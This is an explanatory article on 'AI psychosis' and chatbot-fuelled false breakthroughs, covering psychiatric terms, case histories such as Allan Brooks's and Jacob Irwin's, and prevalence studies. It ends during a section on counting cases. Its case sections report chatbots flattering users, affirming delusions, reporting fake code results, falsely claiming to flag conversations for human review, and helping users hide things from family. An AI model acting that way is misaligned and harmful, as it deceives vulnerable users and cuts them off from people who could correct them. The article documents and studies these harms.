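# "AI psychosis" and false breakthroughs: when belief in a chatbot's verdict outruns outside evidence

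## What does "AI psychosis" mean, and how does it differ from being wrong about a discovery?

"AI psychosis" is a popular name for psychotic symptoms or delusional beliefs that begin or get worse while a person is heavily using a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude. The term is not a diagnosis. It spread through the press in 2025, and psychiatrists have argued about it since.

People in the reported cases came to believe, for example, that the chatbot was conscious, that it loved them, or that they had uncovered a hidden truth about reality. Some believed they had made a major discovery in mathematics, physics, cryptography or AI, based on a chatbot's praise and without confirmation from anyone outside the conversation. Beliefs of this kind are hard to classify because healthy people, including professional scientists, often wrongly believe they have discovered something, but such a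 belief can also be a delusion.

### How a chatbot builds its reply

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text to predict what comes next. When a user sends a message, the software gives the model one long text, called the context, which contains the company's standing instructions, both sides of the conversation so far and the new message. The model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and this repeats until the reply is complete. If the chatbot can search the web or run a program, the results go into the same text.

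Each reply becomes part of the input for the next one. If an early answer calls an idea groundbreaking, that word stays in the context, and nothing marks it as unchecked. Even irrelevant words influence the output. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, describe a test in which researchers asked GPT-4o to continue "He likes yellow. He works as a", and it supplied "school bus driver". Over a long conversation, the influence comes from the user's own vocabulary and theories. Augustin and colleagues distinguish "linguistic alignment", in which the output copies the user's wording and sentence structure, from "hyperpersonalized generation", in which it picks up the user's ideas and personal history and builds on them. They cite a study of 8,011 conversations with people from 75 countries, in which the chatbots adapted their word use to the users more than the users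 adapted to them, though the models studied are now old. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with and praise the user whether or not the user is right, adds to these effects and results largely from how companies train the models.

A new chat starts with none of the user's earlier conversations in its context unless the software has cross-chat memory. This feature keeps notes on earlier conversations, or searches through them, and adds the pieces that look relevant to the new chat's context. It is convenient because users don't have to repeat background information, such as what their job is. But a person who opens a new chat to get a fresh opinion on a theory may get it from a model whose context already includes the theory's name and a summary of the earlier enthusiasm about it.

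### Psychosis, mania and delusion

Psychosis is a syndrome, a cluster of symptoms that can occur in several illnesses. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Tong, Gong and Yao, 2026) describes it as a clinically significant distortion of reality that appears mainly as delusions or hallucinations. A clinical hallucination is a perception with no external cause, such as hearing a voice in an empty room. AI engineers borrowed the word to mean a false statement that a model presents as fact.

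Nielsen and Osler (2026), in *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, point out that neither the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual, nor the World Health Organization's ICD-11 defines psychosis. An earlier DSM spoke of "gross impairment in reality testing", where reality testing is the ability to tell one's own wishes and imaginings from the outside world. Nielsen and Osler find this too all-or-nothing. They put more weight on the loss of insight, where a person can no longer see how strange their view looks to everyone else, and they add that psychosis concerns psychiatry only where it brings distress, dysfunction or suffering. Someone with an anxiety disorder who worries more after a week with a chatbot is unwell, but usually knows that the worry is excessive, and so is not psychotic.

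Mania is a period, typically a week or longer, of abnormally high or irritable mood and energy, often with little need for sleep, racing thoughts and inflated self-confidence. It is distinct from psychosis, but some people in a manic episode also develop delusions.

The DSM-5 describes delusions as "fixed beliefs that are not amenable to change in light of conflicting evidence". That phrase describes how a person holds a belief and does not require the belief to be false. Nielsen and Osler note that it is only a rough guide. It does not reliably separate delusions from religious experience, superstition, conspiracy thinking or what psychiatrists call overvalued ideas, which are convictions that dominate someone's life without quite reaching delusional certainty. The ICD-11 version excludes beliefs that are normal in the person's culture, which helps with religious beliefs but not much with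 a theory of physics that only one person holds.

A grandiose delusion concerns the person's own exceptional powers, identity or mission. The DSM-5's account of delusional disorder includes the conviction of having made some important discovery. *The Difficulties of Grandiose Delusions* (Isham, Loe and colleagues, 2023) suggests that treatment often overlooks such beliefs partly because they can look harmless, even enjoyable. In the paper's interviews, patients described heavy burdens that came with their beliefs. For example, a man who thinks he is Jesus may feel under pressure to save humanity.

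### From an editorial to a headline

The worry predates the term "AI psychosis". In August 2023, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, a psychiatrist at Aarhus University in Denmark, published an editorial in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* asking whether chatbots would generate delusions in people prone to psychosis. He had tried ChatGPT himself and had what he calls a gut feeling about it, according to Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots*. He had no verified cases. As Dolan (2025) recounts in *ChatGPT psychosis?*, Østergaard reasoned that talking to something that seems alive, while knowing it is a machine, might trigger psychosis in people already prone to it. He made up examples of what a doctor might hear. One imaginary patient thought a foreign intelligence agency was spying through the chatbot. Another, whose case resembles a false breakthrough, had devised a plan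 with ChatGPT to save the planet.

Few people read the editorial until 2025. Dolan reports that its monthly views rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June of that year, as news stories about real users multiplied and critics complained that a GPT-4o update had made ChatGPT overly flattering. By August, *Time*, the BBC and the *Washington Post* had all used "AI psychosis" in headlines. Østergaard wrote a second editorial that month, after users, relatives and journalists emailed him describing episodes like the ones he had imagined. He told Aarhus University that he was "quite certain" of a causal link, but that his opinion was "quite uninteresting" until somebody tested the link.

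### One claim, three states

People now use "AI psychosis" for at least three situations that call for different responses: a psychotic episode, a delusional spiral in someone with no diagnosis, and ordinary overconfidence.

Marta, a software engineer, spends six weeks with a chatbot on a method for splitting very large numbers into their prime factors. Much of the world's encryption relies on nobody being able to do this quickly, so a fast method would be a major discovery, and the chatbot has told her so. Her method is fast only when a number's two prime factors are close together, and Pierre de Fermat described it in the 1640s. She has a false breakthrough, meaning a claimed discovery that its author believes is important and correct but that is wrong, empty or already known. A colleague asks her to factor a 617-digit number of the sort that protects bank websites, and her program runs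 all weekend without finding the factors.

Suppose she is embarrassed, looks for the reason and finds Fermat. She may sulk for a week first and try the number twice more, but she has been sleeping and doing her job throughout. This is overconfidence. She was more certain than the evidence warranted, and she changed her mind when the evidence came in.

Suppose she takes the failed test back to the chatbot instead. The chatbot attributes the failure to rounding errors, adds a correction and congratulates her on reaching the hard part. She comes away more certain, and the same thing happens after the next two failures. She is behind at work, sleeps badly and has stopped mentioning the project to her husband, who gets upset about it. This is a delusional spiral, a long conversation in which a user grows steadily more certain of something false while the chatbot affirms it. Still, her certainty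 depends on the chatbot's repeated reassurance. She agrees that a working method should factor the number, and a blunt evening's conversation with a friend who knows the mathematics shakes her confidence.

In the psychotic version, the failed test becomes part of Marta's belief. She thinks that the colleague works for an intelligence agency, that the number was a trap, and that the experts she wrote to are silent because they are afraid. She would no longer accept any result as evidence against the method. She has left her job, alternates between terror and elation, and finds messages to herself in the news. If she has also barely slept for ten days and feels wonderful, a psychiatrist would consider mania. She needs medical care, and a better referee report would not help her.

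The mathematics is identical in all three versions. A number theorist who recognises Fermat's trick can settle the claim without learning anything about Marta's health, and a psychiatrist can assess her without evaluating the mathematics. The terms describe different things (a claim, a conversation, a person's condition), so more than one can apply at once. A spiral may end in an episode, or an episode may start first and then come to involve the chatbot.

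Real cases are less clear than Marta's. Augustin and colleagues note that most reports include no structured psychiatric assessment, so it is often unclear whether someone had a new psychotic episode, a flare-up of an undiagnosed illness, or delusion-like beliefs below the threshold for any diagnosis. They doubt that models of schizophrenia explain much about cases in previously healthy people, and look instead at how people get drawn into conspiracy theories or cults. Tong and colleagues likewise say that some reported cases may involve overvalued ideas reinforced by an agreeable chatbot.

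### The dispute over the name

John Torous, director of digital psychiatry at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, says in the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026) that emergency departments and clinics are seeing something "very different" from what the press describes. He and two co-authors have proposed sorting cases by the AI's role: catalyst of new symptoms, amplifier of old ones, co-author of harmful stories, or object of the delusion.

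In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) argue both for and against creating a new diagnosis. A recognised condition would prompt doctors to ask about chatbots as routinely as they ask about drugs, give researchers shared criteria for counting cases and put pressure on the companies. The reported cases also differ from textbook psychosis. Hallucinations are rare and speech mostly stays orderly. People withdraw from their families but engage intensely with the chatbot, and they gladly let it make their decisions, whereas patients with classic delusions of control feel an outside force intruding.

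But Au Yeung and colleagues note that existing diagnoses may already cover these cases, such as the ICD-11's acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which symptoms arrive suddenly and clear up within weeks. The name "AI psychosis" also implies a cause that nobody has established. And journalists hear about the dramatic cases but not about the heavy users who come to no harm. Au Yeung and colleagues leave the question open and want an agreed working definition first, which seems right given how limited the case material is.

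Many researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions", because most reported cases involve delusions without the other signs of psychosis. "Associated" also doesn't imply causation. Augustin and colleagues define these delusions as persistent false beliefs that a person and a chatbot build up together through sustained interaction, which distinguishes them from emotional dependence on a chatbot or simply trusting it too much. Tong and colleagues prefer "AI-induced psychosis" because they see bizarre beliefs, upended lives and social withdrawal, which they think are closer to schizophrenia. But they rely on much the same press cases as Au Yeung and colleagues, who interpret the withdrawal differently, and press reports are not enough to determine which interpretation is right. Tong and colleagues also say they don't mean "induced" causally, although the word normally implies a cause.

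Nielsen and Osler object to all of these names. Delusions have long drawn on the technology of the day. In 1810 James Tilly Matthews believed that a machine called an air loom was influencing him. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* (Carlbring and Andersson, 2025) mentions later patients who believed they were receiving personal messages through the radio and television. Patients whose delusions share a theme may also have different illnesses. A conviction that the neighbours are spying, for example, can occur in schizophrenia, delusional disorder and Alzheimer's disease, which may need different treatment.

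Nielsen and Osler think the new phenomenon may be a change underlying a user's beliefs, which they call "existential drift". People keep their sense of what is real partly through others, who see the same world from a different perspective and sometimes disagree. A chatbot has no perspective of its own from which to disagree, yet it feels like company. A user can therefore lose touch with the world they share with other people without feeling alone. Counting someone's false beliefs would not detect this drift. Marta would fit the description if she no longer cared what number theorists think, whatever she believed about any particular test. Nielsen and Osler acknowledge that their account is speculative, offer no way to measure the drift, and say it need not involve delusion or psychosis.

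People are using the phrase more and more loosely. Au Yeung and colleagues warned in August 2026 that "AI psychosis" could become internet slang for a model's ordinary errors or for heavy use, and that people already apply it to mania without psychotic symptoms and to intense emotional dependence. An engineer or executive who is too impressed by a chatbot's output, but would change their mind after one failed test, is overconfident. Calling that psychosis makes real cases harder to count and may make someone in the worst version of Marta's situation slower to ask for help.

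## What happened to people who believed they had made a discovery with a chatbot?

The most fully documented case is that of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter from Cobourg, Ontario, with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, he came to believe that he and ChatGPT had invented a new kind of mathematics that could break the encryption protecting the internet. He later gave the New York Times the full transcript of his conversations, more than 3,000 pages in which he had written about 90,000 words and ChatGPT more than a million. *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral* (Hill and Freedman, 2025), reprinted in the Indian newspaper DT Next, tells the story from that transcript. *Man vs. Machine* (Milton, 2026), a profile in Toronto Life, gives more precise dates for the events.

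The two accounts differ on how long Brooks's conversation with the chatbot lasted. Milton counts 19 days, from 6 to 24 May. Hill and Freedman give 300 hours over 21 days, an average of more than 14 hours a day. Brooks had a job and three sons to look after, so the 300 hours may include time when the chat was open but he wasn't using it.

### From pi to "chronoarithmics"

On 6 May Brooks watched a video about pi with his eight-year-old son and afterwards asked ChatGPT to explain the number. He already trusted the chatbot, which had given him recipes, advice during his divorce and, once, reassurance that his dog would probably survive eating some shepherd's pie. The conversation moved on to whether mathematics describes nature, and Brooks remarked that the usual methods looked like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional world. ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Helen Toner,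 a former OpenAI board member who read the transcript for Hill and Freedman, thinks this is where the replies changed from fairly plain and accurate to flattering.

Brooks then suggested that numbers might change over time and take on new properties. ChatGPT replied that he had "pierced the veil" and was putting into words what the most advanced thinkers were only starting to whisper. By Milton's count, this came 36 messages after the first question about pi.

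Around midnight Brooks asked ChatGPT whether he sounded crazy or delusional. "Not even remotely crazy," it answered. When he said he had never finished high school, it cited Leonardo da Vinci as a precedent. Brooks also sensibly sent screenshots to four old friends, but they got excited too. Louis, his best friend of 20 years, told him he might be onto something.

Brooks named the chatbot Lawrence, after the British butler he and his friends joked he would hire once he was rich. ChatGPT named the theory "chronoarithmics", with varying spellings. According to the theory, numbers are not static but "emerge" over time. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA who looked at the material for Hill and Freedman, said that it blurred technical terms with their looser meanings, which makes mathematicians wary. His description suggests that chronoarithmics was mostly too vague to be refuted.

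### Code he could not read

ChatGPT proposed a test on the knapsack problem, a standard puzzle about choosing the most valuable set of items that will fit in a bag. Brooks had no training in programming. ChatGPT told him he needed no experience and walked him through Google Colab, a website that runs Python programs. He waited for hours while code he did not understand ran on his ageing laptop. By the evening of 8 May, two days after the question about pi, ChatGPT was telling him he had something worth patenting.

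Brooks asked where else the theory might apply, and ChatGPT suggested cryptography. Hill and Freedman found that ChatGPT began by writing real programs to attack encryption. When these made little headway, it reported success anyway. Brooks took these reports for experimental proof, but they were only more text from the same conversation. ChatGPT also claimed that it could keep working while he slept, which it could not do. Tao said that when a language model is asked for code to verify something, it will often take the easiest path and "just cheat". A program can print that it has broken a code when it hasn't, and someone who can't read the program sees only that message.

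He still had doubts, and on 13 May he asked whether ChatGPT was stuck in a role-playing loop and the discovery existed only inside their conversation. He was almost exactly right, but ChatGPT denied it and told him he was "deep in the woods of something real".

### Letters to the security agencies

ChatGPT urged Brooks to warn banks and governments, which would be in danger if the result was real. On 15 May he wrote to the US National Security Agency, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police and other institutions, enclosing documents that ChatGPT had prepared. He messaged cryptographers across North America on LinkedIn, claiming to have broken the new encryption standards designed to withstand quantum computers. At ChatGPT's suggestion, he described himself on his profile as an independent researcher. He also rang the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and insisted that the person who answered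 write down his message.

One person replied. Milton describes a cryptography expert who sent Brooks some puzzles to crack and then stopped responding. Hill and Freedman describe a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. They may well be the same person. Either request was a fair test of the theory, and neither account describes Brooks passing it.

Brooks probably got no reply from anyone else because people who work in cryptography receive a lot of mail like his. ChatGPT told him that they were not answering because his findings were so serious, which turned their silence into evidence for the theory, as in the worst version of Marta's story. On 17 May it wrote that surveillance by at least one national security agency was "now probable". Brooks began looking through his curtains for a black van and checking the school drop-off line for unfamiliar faces. He texted Louis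 to forget everything he had told him.

By now Brooks was spending more than ten hours a day on ChatGPT, eating little and sleeping badly. He had smoked cannabis for decades and was now smoking more. His work suffered. His youngest son told him, in tears, "I hate pi." His older brother came to visit, was shocked, and told him to snap out of it. Brooks told ChatGPT that his brother suspected mania with delusions of grandeur. ChatGPT replied with reasons why his brother thought so and reasons why Brooks was not having delusions of grandeur, and offered to help write a simpler version of the story for him.

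Meanwhile, ChatGPT applied the theory to dolphin communication, a levitation machine and a force-field vest. On 18 May it declared its collaboration with Brooks the first recorded framework for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human thinking. Finally, it claimed to have decoded a radio signal from deep space. Brooks wrote to astronomers, including Jill Tarter, a well-known figure in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, but nobody answered. He could understand Tarter ignoring him, but it bothered him that none of the dozens of junior researchers he had also written to were curious about a message from aliens.

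### The collapse and the complaint

Brooks asked ChatGPT for a reality check more than 50 times, by Hill and Freedman's count, and it reassured him each time. When he asked near the end whether it might all be a hallucination, ChatGPT replied that "the work is sound". On 24 May he described the project in neutral terms to Google's Gemini, which had flattered him a week earlier. This time Gemini put the chance that his discovery was real near zero. He passed messages between the two chatbots for half an hour, until ChatGPT told him that none of it was real.

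Brooks was devastated and demanded that ChatGPT report itself to OpenAI. It answered that it was "going to escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI", then claimed that it had submitted several critical flags and that the conversation now counted as a high-severity incident. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who studied the full chats, discovered that none of this had happened, as Nolan (2025) recounts in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. According to Futurism's summary of his analysis, ChatGPT cannot trigger a human review and has no access to the system that flags troubling conversations. Adler had worked at OpenAI for four years, yet the messages were so insistent that he asked the company whether it had added the ability since he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not.

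After Brooks turned on ChatGPT, it produced pages of apology, including a PDF called "gaslighting log". It generated this text the same way it had generated the praise, by continuing the conversation, which was now about a betrayed man demanding accountability. The apologies are therefore not reliable evidence of what had happened, though people naturally read them as the truth finally coming out. ChatGPT's promise of a human review also fit that conversation, but it was false.

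Brooks also complained to OpenAI himself. Adler found the company's replies largely generic, and when Brooks described psychological harm, they gave advice about personalisation settings. Eventually a support agent wrote that the case went beyond ordinary errors and showed "a critical failure in the safeguards". Brooks has since sued OpenAI and now works full time for the Human Line Project, a support group for people with similar experiences.

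It is unclear whether Brooks was ill. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagrees about the cannabis. The therapist he began seeing in July did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional. The two opinions don't really contradict each other, because Vasan had only the text and the therapist met Brooks more than a month after his belief had collapsed. He never stopped doubting the theory and gave it up within an hour of hearing sustained contradiction, which is unlike a fixed delusion. But he also watched for black vans, which goes beyond ordinary overconfidence, so "delusional spiral" describes him better than either term.

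### Faster than light

Jacob Irwin's case began much like Brooks's and ended in hospital. Irwin, a 30-year-old IT worker in Wisconsin, is on the autism spectrum and had no previous diagnosis of mental illness. In March 2025, some months after a long relationship ended, he started discussing with ChatGPT his idea for a spacecraft engine that would travel faster than light, and he asked it to find flaws in the theory. By May it was telling him the theory was sound. The Wall Street Journal's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse* (2025) is based on interviews with Irwin and his mother and a review of all his chats from 1 May. The review does not cover the earlier weeks, when the theory took shape.

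Irwin planned to publish a paper on an open-access website on 24 May, his birthday. At a family dinner shortly before, his parents and sister asked how he had tested the theory, and he said he had run everything by ChatGPT. He told the chatbot that he hoped he wasn't crazy, and it replied, "Crazy people don't stop to ask, 'Am I crazy?'" Brooks was repeatedly asking much the same question that month. When Irwin's mother worried that he was spiralling, ChatGPT told him he was "ascending". He was barely sleeping or eating. On 26 May, after he had behaved aggressively towards his sister, his mother took him to an emergency department, where doctors diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms. He left a psychiatric hospital after a day, returned for 17 days, and had another episode in late June.

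Irwin later sued OpenAI, and his lawsuit gives larger numbers. *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis* (Steakin, 2025) reports his claims that he spent 63 days in hospital between May and August, lost his house as well as his job, and at one point sent more than 1,400 messages in 48 hours, an average of about one every two minutes. These are one side's allegations, but hospital records and chat logs could settle most of them.

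The Journal's headline and the lawsuit both emphasize an "admission" by ChatGPT. Irwin's mother had asked it to "self-report what went wrong", and it listed its failures at length. But her prompt presupposed that something had gone wrong, and a chatbot can't reliably explain its past motives. The chats themselves are much better evidence of what it did.

### Stock markets, an app and a mind in the basement

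The best medical evidence comes from Denmark. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (2026) describes a man in his twenties who became sure he could predict the stock market and so protect Europe from the tariffs the United States had imposed in April 2025. He had been using ChatGPT for his master's thesis. Then he uploaded about 200 pages of his diary, asked for a psychological assessment, and felt that it knew him. Over the next four weeks he developed a belief system around a secret resistance movement dating back to the beginning of the universe. ChatGPT told him his insight was groundbreaking, linked his thoughts to the news, and advised him to keep them from people who would not understand. He contacted prominent politicians and spent two days wandering the grounds of parliament, until the security service asked him to leave.

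The hospital staff who admitted him heard about ChatGPT but did not look into it. His psychiatrist read the full log only when the patient contacted a journalist, about six months after his discharge. The psychiatrist saw from it how grandiose his beliefs were and settled on a diagnosis of a manic episode with psychotic symptoms. His physical examination and blood tests were normal, he took no drugs, and neither he nor his family had any history of mental illness. But he was under strain, because both his parents had recently been diagnosed with serious illnesses and another close relative was dying. Østergaard, who had predicted such cases in 2023, co-wrote the report. He and his co-authors agree with the patient that he would not have fallen ill without ChatGPT, though they acknowledge that nobody can know this.

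In May 2026, the BBC published the story of a neurologist in Japan whom it calls Taka. He began discussing his work with ChatGPT in April 2025 and became convinced that he had invented a groundbreaking medical app. In the chat logs that the BBC saw, ChatGPT calls him a "revolutionary thinker" and urges him to build the app. By June he believed that he could read minds. He says that ChatGPT confirmed his fear that his backpack held a bomb and told him to leave it in a toilet at Tokyo Station. The logs he shared do not cover that exchange, so this claim rests on his memory of a time when he was psychotic. At home he assaulted his wife, who escaped and called the police, and he spent two months in hospital.

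James, a technology worker and married father in New York State who goes by his middle name, believed that he was rescuing a conscious AI. *They thought they were making technological breakthroughs. It was an AI-sparked delusion*, Gold's 2025 report for CNN, draws on chat logs that James shared. He had been pasting old conversations into ChatGPT so that it could pick up where they left off. One day it recalled them unprompted. James did not know that OpenAI had extended ChatGPT's memory of past chats, and he took the recall as a sign of a mind. He spent nearly $1,000 on a computer for his basement and followed ChatGPT's instructions, command by command, to build the "digital God" a new home. He told his wife that he was making something like Amazon's Alexa, and ChatGPT praised the cover story because "it buys us time". After nine weeks he read the New York Times article about Brooks and,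 about halfway through, recognised himself in it.

Milton describes two more Canadian cases, relying mainly on the men's own accounts. Joe Alary set out to build a caring AI assistant and came to believe that he was close to a grand unified theory of physics. He hired programmers, who found disconnected scraps of imitation code in his files. Each day, he had been overwriting the previous day's work. Tom Millar, a former correctional officer with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), turned to ChatGPT for help with a compensation claim. The chatbot later called him a visionary for his theory of the Big Bang. He applied to be pope, spent time in a psychiatric ward, and stopped believing the theory only after his wife had left him.

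### The common sequence

| Person | Earlier mental health | Drugs, medication and sleep | Money | What came before the belief ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | No diagnosis | Cannabis, increasing; poor sleep | A ChatGPT subscription | Experts' silence, then a second chatbot |
| Irwin | No mental illness; autism | Very little sleep | Lost his job | Hospital treatment and hearing of similar cases |
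| Danish man | No diagnosis | A little alcohol; about 8 hours' sleep | No unusual spending | Hospital stay and some weeks at home |
| Taka | No delusions, mania or psychosis | No information | No information | Two months in hospital |
| James | No psychosis | Low-dose antidepressant | Nearly $1,000 | An article about Brooks |
| Alary | No information | Refused mood stabilisers | More than $25,000 | Programmers inspected his files |
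| Millar | PTSD | No information | No information | His wife's departure |

These stories follow a similar course. Most began with practical help, which gave the person good reason to trust the chatbot. The conversation then moved to something personal or speculative, where mistakes are harder to notice, and the chatbot began to offer praise. The BBC found the same progression in 14 people from six countries, including users of other companies' chatbots, and reported that it usually led to a joint mission, such as founding a company or announcing a breakthrough. The patient in the Danish report also fits a similar flowchart, which other researchers had drawn up from cases in the press. The flowchart is loose enough to fit many stories, though in this case a psychiatrist has read the patient's whole chat log.

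The chatbots also helped cut these people off from family or treatment that might have corrected their beliefs. ChatGPT explained away the concerns of Brooks's brother and Irwin's mother, advised the Danish man to keep quiet and helped James deceive his wife. Alary's chatbot endorsed his doubts about the mood stabilisers a hospital had prescribed, and he did not take them.

Loneliness explains less than one might expect. *Researchers Identify 3 Key Drivers Behind 'AI Psychosis'* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that researchers in Britain and Germany who compared published cases describe an "amplification spiral", a loop that reinforces itself when a user lacks the reality checks that friends or professionals might provide. But Brooks consulted friends on the first night, and they encouraged him. The Danish man had a girlfriend, a close family and friends, and occasionally saw a psychologist. These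 men lacked somebody who both knew the subject and had looked at the claim.

Even a real check can mislead if it tests the wrong thing. Adam Hourican, a former civil servant in Northern Ireland, heard from the chatbot Grok that its maker, xAI, was discussing him in meetings. He looked up the people it named and took their existence as proof, though it showed only that the names were real, not that xAI had discussed him. He ended up waiting outside his house with a hammer at three in the morning for a van that never came.

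Sleep loss can help bring on mania as well as result from it, but neither sleep loss nor drugs explain the Danish man's case. His smartwatch recorded about eight hours of sleep a night, although his family thought he was sleeping less than usual. Most of what is known about the other men's sleep, drug use and earlier health comes from them or their families, because a chat log contains only what somebody typed.

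The cases differ most in how they ended. Brooks, James and Alary gave up their beliefs when they came across the right piece of information. Irwin, Taka and the Danish man needed hospital care. Taka's delusions continued after he quit ChatGPT. The Danish man kept chatting on the ward, and the chatbot kept confirming his beliefs, while the staff saw his symptoms fade. He later admitted that he had still been psychotic when he left and had known what to say to get out, so his improvement on the ward may have been partly an act.

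All of these episodes began in the spring or summer of 2025, and the chatbot was nearly always ChatGPT. Models have changed a lot since then. Etienne Brisson, who founded the Human Line Project, told the BBC in 2026 that the group had also heard from people who spiralled while using the latest models, but the BBC's report gives no details of those cases. Well-documented cases involving newer models may take time to appear. The Danish man fell ill in the spring of 2025, and his psychiatrist's report came out in August 2026.

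## How common is it, and do chatbots cause it?

Nobody knows how many people have had an AI-associated delusion, because nobody has examined a representative sample of chatbot users. The available numbers come from a company's analysis of its own traffic, a support group, two sets of hospital records and a survey of a blog's readers, and none of them measures how often chatbots make people ill.

### Half a million people a week

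The largest number comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated in October 2025 that around 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show "possible signs of mental health emergencies related to psychosis or mania". ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users, so The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* put the number at about 560,000 people.

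OpenAI looked for signs of illness, whatever the cause. Its estimate would include a man who has had schizophrenia for ten years and writes to ChatGPT one night in terror of his neighbours, and might include a woman in a manic episode who has no delusions. It therefore doesn't measure how many people have AI-associated delusions, or how often ChatGPT causes harm, since ChatGPT may have made a given person worse, made no difference or persuaded them to see a doctor.

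Many people with psychosis would be using ChatGPT even if it had no effect on anyone's mind. A large meta-analysis found about 27 new cases of psychotic disorder per 100,000 people each year. At that rate, a population of 800 million would have more than 200,000 new cases a year without chatbots, in addition to everyone who is already ill.

Small errors also matter when measuring something so rare. If OpenAI's method wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would produce 400,000 false alarms a week. OpenAI acknowledges that such conversations are hard to detect and measure, and according to The Decoder, it warns that the estimates are rough. The method could also miss people. Allan Brooks spent much of his three weeks discussing numbers and encryption, which a program may not flag as a psychiatric emergency.

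### People who came forward

The Human Line Project, the support group where Brooks now works, counts the people who contact it. Etienne Brisson founded it in March 2025, while his relative was in hospital. He received ten responses in the first week, six of them describing hospitalisations or deaths, according to The Logic, a Canadian business news site. The group had almost 300 cases by late 2025, and The Logic reported in 2026 that the group had helped 357 people.

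These people chose to come forward, and nobody knows how many others had similar experiences and didn't. The count can also rise because a newspaper mentioned the group. The count shows that cases exist, but not how common they are.

The collections of cases also overlap. The Human Line Project referred 12 of the 19 people in a Stanford study of chat logs. An early paper by the psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin and colleagues took its 17 cases from news articles (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2025). Brooks has appeared in newspapers, a magazine and a lawsuit, and he seems to be the unnamed man with a "groundbreaking mathematical formula" in the medical journal article *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026). Adding up the cases in these sources would count him several times.

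### Two searches of hospital records

Researchers can at least count cases in hospital records against a known number of patients. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients treated by the Central Denmark Region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings suggested by ChatGPT, such as "ChatJPT" (Petrova, 2026, in *AI and mental health*). Of more than ten million notes, 181 mentioned chatbots, and these came from the records of 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients.

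Delusions worsened in only 11 of the 38 patients. Others had suicidal thoughts or eating disorders that chatbot use seemed to aggravate, and a few had worsening mania or obsessive-compulsive disorder. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that looked constructive, for example to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

The Danish figure, 38 out of 54,000, also happens to be 0.07%, but it doesn't confirm OpenAI's because it covers almost three years, includes several kinds of harm and applies to people already in psychiatric care.

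Doctors in the region don't routinely ask about chatbots, so the study could include a case only if the patient mentioned one and somebody wrote it down. Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that he and his colleagues saw "the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, but the records can't show how many cases were missed. Notes of possible harm became clearly more frequent over time, which he attributes partly to greater awareness among staff.

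The other search was at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, where clinicians had noticed more patients with delusions about AI. Zachary Bergson and colleagues published the results in *JAMA Psychiatry* in October 2026. Of the 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and mid-April 2026, they classified 28, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

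According to an earlier version of the paper, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, the researchers selected patients by searching for terms such as "AI" and "ChatGPT" and keeping only those with a diagnosis of psychosis. Three raters then read the notes and sorted the remaining 73 patients into 28 with "AI psychosis", 17 whose chatbot use was neutral, and 28 who had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

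In the study's best-known result, 61% of the AI psychosis group (17 of 28 patients) were having their first psychotic episode. The share was 29% among patients who had delusions about AI without documented use. *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026), a Korean article on the study, reports a share of 17.6% (3 of 17) among neutral users.

The 61% is the share of chatbot cases that were first episodes, and the share of first episodes that involve a chatbot could be tiny. Nor does it mean that chatbots started these episodes. The raters used the four roles that John Torous and his co-authors had proposed, and judged the chatbot to be an amplifier of existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 patients and a catalyst of new ones in only 3. So in at least 14 of the 17 first episodes, they did not think the chatbot had set off the illness.

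First episodes may have been so common because people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, as Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News. Doctors also tend to take a fuller history from a patient with a new illness, so they may be more likely to hear about the chatbot.

The 0.013% figure has its own problems. The denominator includes everyone who received mental health care for any condition, whether or not they had ever used a chatbot. As in Denmark, the count includes only cases that somebody recorded, and the rating system has not been clinically validated. The researchers point out that 24 of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model. Most of the cases would probably have fallen in that period anyway, because it makes up more than half of the study and ChatGPT gained a huge number of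 users during it.

### Does anyone count false breakthroughs?

None of these sources gives a separate count of false breakthroughs. The closest to a count is a reader survey by the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, published in Astral Codex Ten's *In Search Of AI Psychosis*. He asked whether respondents, their family, their co-workers or their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis. He didn't reveal the topic beforehand, so that people with a story to tell wouldn't be more likely to take part.

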